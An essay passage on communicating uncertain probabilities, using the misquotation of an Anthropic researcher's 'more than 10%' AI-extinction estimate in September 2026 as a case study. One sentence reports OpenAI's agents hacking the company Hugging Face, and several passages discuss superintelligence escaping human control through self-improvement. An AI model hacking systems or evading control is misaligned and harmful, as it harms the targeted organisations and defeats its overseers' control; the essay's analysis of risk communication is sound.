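Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, suggests that people who fear false precision should still give a precise number and say how much they expect it to change, which he calls its resilience. For example, a person might give a 50% chance that a fair coin lands heads, and a 50% chance that it is before noon in a town she has never heard of. She can't improve her estimate for the coin, but looking up the time in the town would take a few seconds and move that estimate to almost 0% or 100%.

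Lewis gives the example of estimating a 12% chance of famine in South Sudan this year and adding that another five hours of work would probably move the estimate by six percentage points. A forecaster could instead say 12% and give a range for what superforecasters would say, such as 0% to 45%. Lewis recommends this comparison with better estimators when nobody will ever learn the true value, as with the probability of extinction.

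Rounding 12% to 10% would introduce an error of one sixth, which would carry over into anything calculated from the rounded number. The study of the intelligence agencies' word tables found that most forecasters lose little accuracy from moderate rounding, and someone might object that a decision that depends on such a small difference is not worth taking seriously. Lewis replies that the estimate behind such a decision deserves more work, and that if there is no time for that, the unrounded number is still the better guess. He agrees that this precision doesn't matter for everyday estimates, such as telling a friend when one will be back from town.

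Reporting resilience deals fairly well with Nanda's first reason for refusing to give a number. He could give one and say that he wouldn't be surprised if a month's work doubled or halved it. That wouldn't address his other reason, that people attach too much importance to these numbers.

Ana can also use resilience to check her estimate for consistency. If she is at 10% and thinks a month of study is equally likely to take her to 5% or 15%, her current estimate is the average of the two, as it should be. If she expects to end up at either 15% or 20%, she should raise her estimate now. Although nobody can score her forecast of extinction, she can find out in a month whether she correctly predicted how her estimate would change. Lewis suggests keeping a record of such predictions to practice calibration.

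Alexander and Lewis agree that the number should be given, but Alexander leaves it to the listener to ask how much evidence supports it. He would give the same tiny probability to the claim that vaccines cause autism and the claim that drinking monkey blood does, although dozens of excellent studies support his view on vaccines and nobody has ever proposed the other idea. Asking works in conversation, but readers of a report usually can't ask its author, so Lewis's advice is better for anything published.

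People may remember the number and forget the warning that came with it. Marcus praises Katja Grace for telling an audience that she had put the probability of doom at 19% that morning, but that they shouldn't give it much weight because she might change it the next day. AI Impacts' *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* summarizes a somewhat reassuring study. When communicators expressed uncertainty numerically, people became appropriately less confident in the number but didn't lose trust in its source. This may not hold for a personal guess about extinction, because people have less reason to trust the source.

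### Disclosing part of an answer

A researcher who doesn't want to publish her full estimate can still publish something. Ana puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, or at 15% if AI systems that outperform people at almost all work arrive by then. The table shows what she could release.

| Form | What Ana could publish | Reason for refusing that it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Range | "5% to 20%" | No single number seems right |
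| Bound | "More than 1%" | She trusts only part of her judgment |
| Conditional figure | "15% if such systems arrive" | The total mixes different questions |
| Anonymous pooling | One unnamed answer among 30 | Her employer or the press may react |
| Sealed record | A dated note that she opens later | Others may copy her number |

If a researcher gives a range, she should say what it means. "5% to 20%" could be an imprecise credence, a prediction of where she would end up after more study, or a guess at what her colleagues think. A reader who doesn't know which is meant may take the midpoint, 12.5%.

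A bound is most useful when it is close to the level of risk that would change a decision. "Non-zero" is also a bound, but hardly any decision depends on whether the risk is exactly zero. One commenter on Yudkowsky's thread tells ordinary people that his figure is above 1%, and adds that a passenger plane with a 1% chance of crashing on its next flight wouldn't take off. The comparison shows what a low bound means in practice, even to someone who dislikes probabilities.

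A conditional figure lets an expert answer only the part of the question she knows about. An engineer could say how dangerous a certain kind of system would be without guessing whether governments will allow it. But people tend to drop the condition when they repeat the figure, so Ana's 15% would sound like an unconditional forecast. She can make this less likely by also giving her probability for the condition, although in her case readers could then work out most of her total.

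Anonymous pooling protects people only if the organizer is careful. Suppose a company publishes the average estimate of its five safety researchers, 12%, and then publishes a new average of 15% after a sixth joins. If the others haven't changed their minds, anyone can calculate that the newcomer said 30%, because 6 × 15 − 5 × 12 = 30.

Organizers can hide individual answers by having each researcher privately toss a coin. On heads she says "yes", and on tails she says truthfully whether her credence is above 10%. If 70% of a large group say "yes", about 50 percentage points come from people who tossed heads, and the other 20 come from the half who answered truthfully. About 40% of the group therefore have a credence above 10%, but nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" was truthful or due to the coin. Anyone who says "no" does reveal a credence of 10% or less, so the method mainly protects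 people who don't want a reputation for alarmism.

To make a sealed record, Ana writes down the event, the date, her credence and her reasons, and adds some random characters. She runs the text through a hash function, which turns it into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse, and publishes only the code. When she later releases the text, anyone can recompute the code and check that the text is unchanged. Without the random characters, someone who guessed her wording could try every percentage from 0 to 100 until the code matched.

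A dishonest researcher could seal one record with 5% and another with 60%, then open whichever looked better. A third party can prevent this by registering only one record per person, with an opening date that the researcher fixes in advance. Sealing Ana's number prevents people from copying or misquoting it before that date, but also from using it to make a decision.

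## Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" in September 2026

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, published his estimate on X in September 2026. Within about two days, news reports had misstated the number, the deadline and who gave the estimate. Ana could avoid being misquoted by sealing hers.

### What the three researchers wrote

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes his claim that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." He added that many senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

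Hubinger replied that evening in a post reproduced in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026). He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He gave his own estimate as ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making such a system do what people intend.

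In a follow-up, Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. He said this was happening faster than "we" had thought.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also posted "in a personal capacity" that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years. He wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. In his view, existing methods can nudge AI systems towards better behavior but can't robustly align them. He thought developers carried on because of commercial incentives and a belief that they were racing less responsible rivals.

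Only Hubinger gave a probability. Coxon and Marks said that AI "could" cause extinction, which someone could say whether they put the probability of extinction at 1% or 60%. Hubinger wrote "we" when he said that AI could kill everyone, but "I personally" when he gave the number. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* points out that he also chose a longer period than Coxon. Agreeing that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade doesn't commit him to a probability above 10% by then.

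His figure is more alarming than the 10% median in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, because the survey's question also covered severe disempowerment and had no ten-year limit.

### How the press changed the claim

Many outlets quoted the post correctly somewhere in their reports, and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept both the lower bound and the ten-year period in its headline. Most of the changes appeared in headlines, summaries and paraphrases, often on the same page as the correct quotation.

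The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, made three changes to the claim, but the article's first sentence credited the right person. Scripps News, in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, and KEYT carried a CNN wire story that reversed the figure. Other changes appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) and Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026).

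| Part of the claim | Hubinger's post | Altered version | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | ">10%" | "10%" | Headlines in Maxwell and the Los Angeles Times |
| Lower bound | ">10%" | "under 10%" | Scripps News, KEYT |
| Lower bound | ">10%" | "non-zero chance" | Axios |
| Period | "within the next decade" | "this decade" | Summary in the Los Angeles Times |
| Period | "within the next decade" | "by 2030" | Headline in Chen |
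| Attribution | Hubinger, a current employee | Coxon | Headline in Chen |
| Attribution | Hubinger, a current employee | Hubinger, as a former employee | Briefly |
| Personal view | "I personally" | "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" | Summary in the Los Angeles Times |
| Personal view | "I personally" | "some experts privately fear" | Summary in Open Magazine |
| Condition | none | "without proper safeguards" | Summary in Maxwell |

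"Under 10%" is the worst of these errors, because no probability is both under 10% and more than 10%. Perhaps someone misread the symbol. "10%" is much closer, but it turns a lower bound into an estimate. Hubinger's post would be true if his credence were 11% or 60%. Readers can reasonably guess that it is nearer 11% than 60%, because someone at 60% would normally say "more than half". They make a similar guess when they take the climate panel's "likely" to exclude near certainty. This is still a guess, and anyone who enters 10% for him in an average of experts' estimates will make the average too low.

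Ten years after the post is September 2036, while the end of 2030 was about four years and four months away. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% risk over the ten years would mean 4.4% by the end of 2030, and a 10% risk by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% by September 2036. The choice of deadline therefore changes the implied risk by more than a factor of two. The true gap is probably larger, because Hubinger was worried about systems that did not exist yet, so more of his risk should fall in the later years.

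Coxon's phrase "end of the decade" probably got attached to Hubinger's number. Red Hot Cyber made a stranger change, quoting Hubinger as saying the percentage "will exceed 10% within the next decade". This makes the decade the period in which the probability will rise, rather than the period in which extinction might happen.

Hubinger's number was unconditional, so it already allowed for the chance that somebody finds adequate safeguards in time. Suppose he thought there was a 60% chance of finding them and that they would remove the danger. To reach 10% overall, he would have to put the risk without safeguards at 25%. A reader who takes his 10% as the risk without safeguards would calculate an overall risk of only 4%.

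Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the day after Hubinger's post, did make a conditional claim. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", in which case "most people could die". He gave no probability for the condition, and most people dying is a different event from everyone dying.

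Who gave the number affects how much readers trust it. Coxon told Axios that he had left before any of his equity vested, so he no longer gained from raising Anthropic's valuation (Axios' *Scoop* (2026) puts the vesting date two months away). Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. A reader who attributes Hubinger's estimate to Coxon will worry less about that conflict of interest, but will also miss that it came from the person whose job is to prevent the disaster.

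Hubinger used "I" when he gave his estimate, so attributing it to "researchers" makes one man's estimate sound like several that agree. Reporters had some excuse, because he also used "we", but only for the claim that AI could kill everyone. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* was more careful and reported that Anthropic had not officially assigned a probability to extinction.

Most people who heard the number probably heard it from the news. Coxon's post had over 110 million views by 9 September, while Hubinger's had more than 10 million in an early count.

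### Anthropic's "low" risk

Anthropic declined to comment on the posts to some reporters, and pointed CNN to Hubinger's follow-up about present models. The company gave its own view in its formal risk assessments, which International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes. In August, Anthropic found a low risk that one of its models, if misaligned, would exploit a powerful organization's systems. It found a similarly low risk that highly capable AI would carry out automated research and development, leading to "catastrophic harm initiated by the AI".

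Hubinger and his employer, Anthropic, could both be right, because Anthropic was assessing only particular routes to catastrophic harm. The difference between extinction and catastrophic harm doesn't reconcile their views by itself. Catastrophic harm includes extinction as well as disasters that leave survivors, so for the same systems and the same period it must be at least as probable as extinction.

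The systems and periods matter more. Anthropic was assessing the danger from present models, and it can revise its answer when it builds new ones. Hubinger was looking ten years ahead, at superintelligence that any company might build. Someone could give today's models a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe before new ones replace them. She could also think there is a 35% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence within ten years, and a 30% chance that it then kills everyone. Multiplying the last two gives a 10.5% chance of extinction from superintelligence built in that period, so she can agree with both Anthropic and Hubinger.

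A series of low risks can also add up. Like "likely", "low" doesn't specify a probability. If a company used it for a 1% risk in each half-year, it could honestly report a low risk 20 times over ten years, even though the total risk for that period would be about 18%.

The second part of Anthropic's assessment is closest to Hubinger's worry, because automated research is how AI systems would improve themselves. Anthropic said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before and was seeing "early signs of potential acceleration". Somebody who expects a danger to arrive later in the decade should expect assessments to change in this direction. Anthropic's assessment and Hubinger's estimate would conflict if Anthropic had built a self-improving superintelligence and still called the risk low, while Hubinger thought this system had more than a 10% chance of killing everyone.

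### Geoffrey Hinton's two figures

"I personally" separates Hubinger's view from Anthropic's, but readers can't tell from it whether he had already taken into account the opinions of people who disagree with him. Taking those opinions into account seems to change Geoffrey Hinton's answer a great deal.

Hinton's published figure is a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. He has reportedly said that his own view is above 50%, and that he gives the lower figure because other people he knows are less worried. If that account is right, 50% or more is his independent impression and 10–20% is his all-things-considered credence. If his independent impression were exactly 50% and the people he has in mind averaged 5%, he would have to give his own view between one ninth and one third of the weight to arrive at 10–20%. He would then be deferring heavily to others, even though he helped invent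 the technology.

JLW Newsletter (2026) instead presents the two figures as a change in Hinton's view, from roughly 50% in 2023 to 10–20% eighteen months later. A reader would conclude that he had become less worried, but the lower figure is not evidence of that if he holds both at once.

Axios described Hinton's 10–20% as an echo of Hubinger's position. But if Hubinger's figure is an independent impression, it should be compared with Hinton's 50%. Hubinger's and Hinton's estimates may also cover different periods. The newsletter gives Hinton's estimate a 30-year deadline, which Axios leaves out. If the risk is the same every year, Hubinger's minimum of 10% over ten years becomes 27% over thirty, which is above Hinton's range.

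The same Axios article also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". That phrase could cover many outcomes in which most people survive.

Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates these probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" and reporting a "gut feeling". This must apply to his own figures, so the difference between 10% and 20% probably means little. He can still know that his gut feeling is much gloomier than his colleagues', and his two figures are useful because they keep that information separate.

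### What critics said

Many people took Hubinger's post as either a blunder or an advertisement, because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was "shocked" and that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". But the post did not win her over, and she pleaded with investors not to put money into the company. Telling the public that the company has no plan for controlling its future product also seems unlikely to help it sell shares.

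Other critics suspected that the leading companies wanted regulation because it would keep out new competitors. That motive could explain why a company publicizes a danger, but it isn't evidence of how large the danger is. The optimists whom the Los Angeles Times describes objected more directly, arguing that people usually fix problems before they become disasters and that even a very capable AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. Anyone convinced by these arguments has a reason to give a lower probability, whatever Hubinger's motives were.

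Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies to Coxon more shocking than the resignation. An astronomer who gives a 10% chance of an asteroid impact isn't threatening anybody, because she has no control over the asteroid. Anthropic's decisions do affect the probability Hubinger was estimating, so people could reasonably ask why the company was still building the technology. Marks answered that Anthropic was in a race with less responsible rivals. That answer works only if Anthropic's participation makes a catastrophe less likely, and none of the three researchers gave a number for that effect.

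The same figure also sounded different depending on the comparison. Axios made 10% sound intolerable by asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Tom's Hardware joked that the risk was slightly lower than the New York Jets' chance of reaching the football playoffs, which makes it sound like something that won't happen.

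Axios suggested that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. That is probably true of how some researchers talk, but it isn't a reason to worry less, because an uncertain estimate can be too low as well as too high, and Hubinger had given only a minimum.

### Policy and public opinion in the first days

The clearest link to policy is in Britain, where Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister, wrote a letter on 9 September calling for a multinational treaty on AI. The radio station Gaydio reports that he cited Hubinger's comments. But Hubinger had also written that AI could kill everyone and that his company had no plan to prevent it, so Jones might have written the same letter even if Hubinger had given no probability.

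The warning did not persuade the whole US government. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that the Pentagon rejected it. Senator Bernie Sanders was planning to brief other senators on AI's dangers the following week, but he had already written to AI companies in August to ask for a pause and then proposed a ban on superintelligence.

Other measures started too early for the number to have caused them. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* mentions a House bill that would let Congress switch off dangerous models. Its sponsors introduced it in July, after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. California's governor signed two bills on auditing AI systems in the same week as Hubinger's post, but the state's lawmakers had already passed them. The number may have increased support for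 such measures, though the dates alone can't show this.

There is even less evidence about public opinion. Coxon's post had over 150 million views by 10 September, but a view means only that X displayed the post to someone. A pollster would have needed to ask the same people for their estimates before and after 8 September to find out whether Hubinger's number changed their minds. The second survey should also have asked what they thought Hubinger had said, because anyone who read that he put the chance "under 10%" might reasonably have become less worried.
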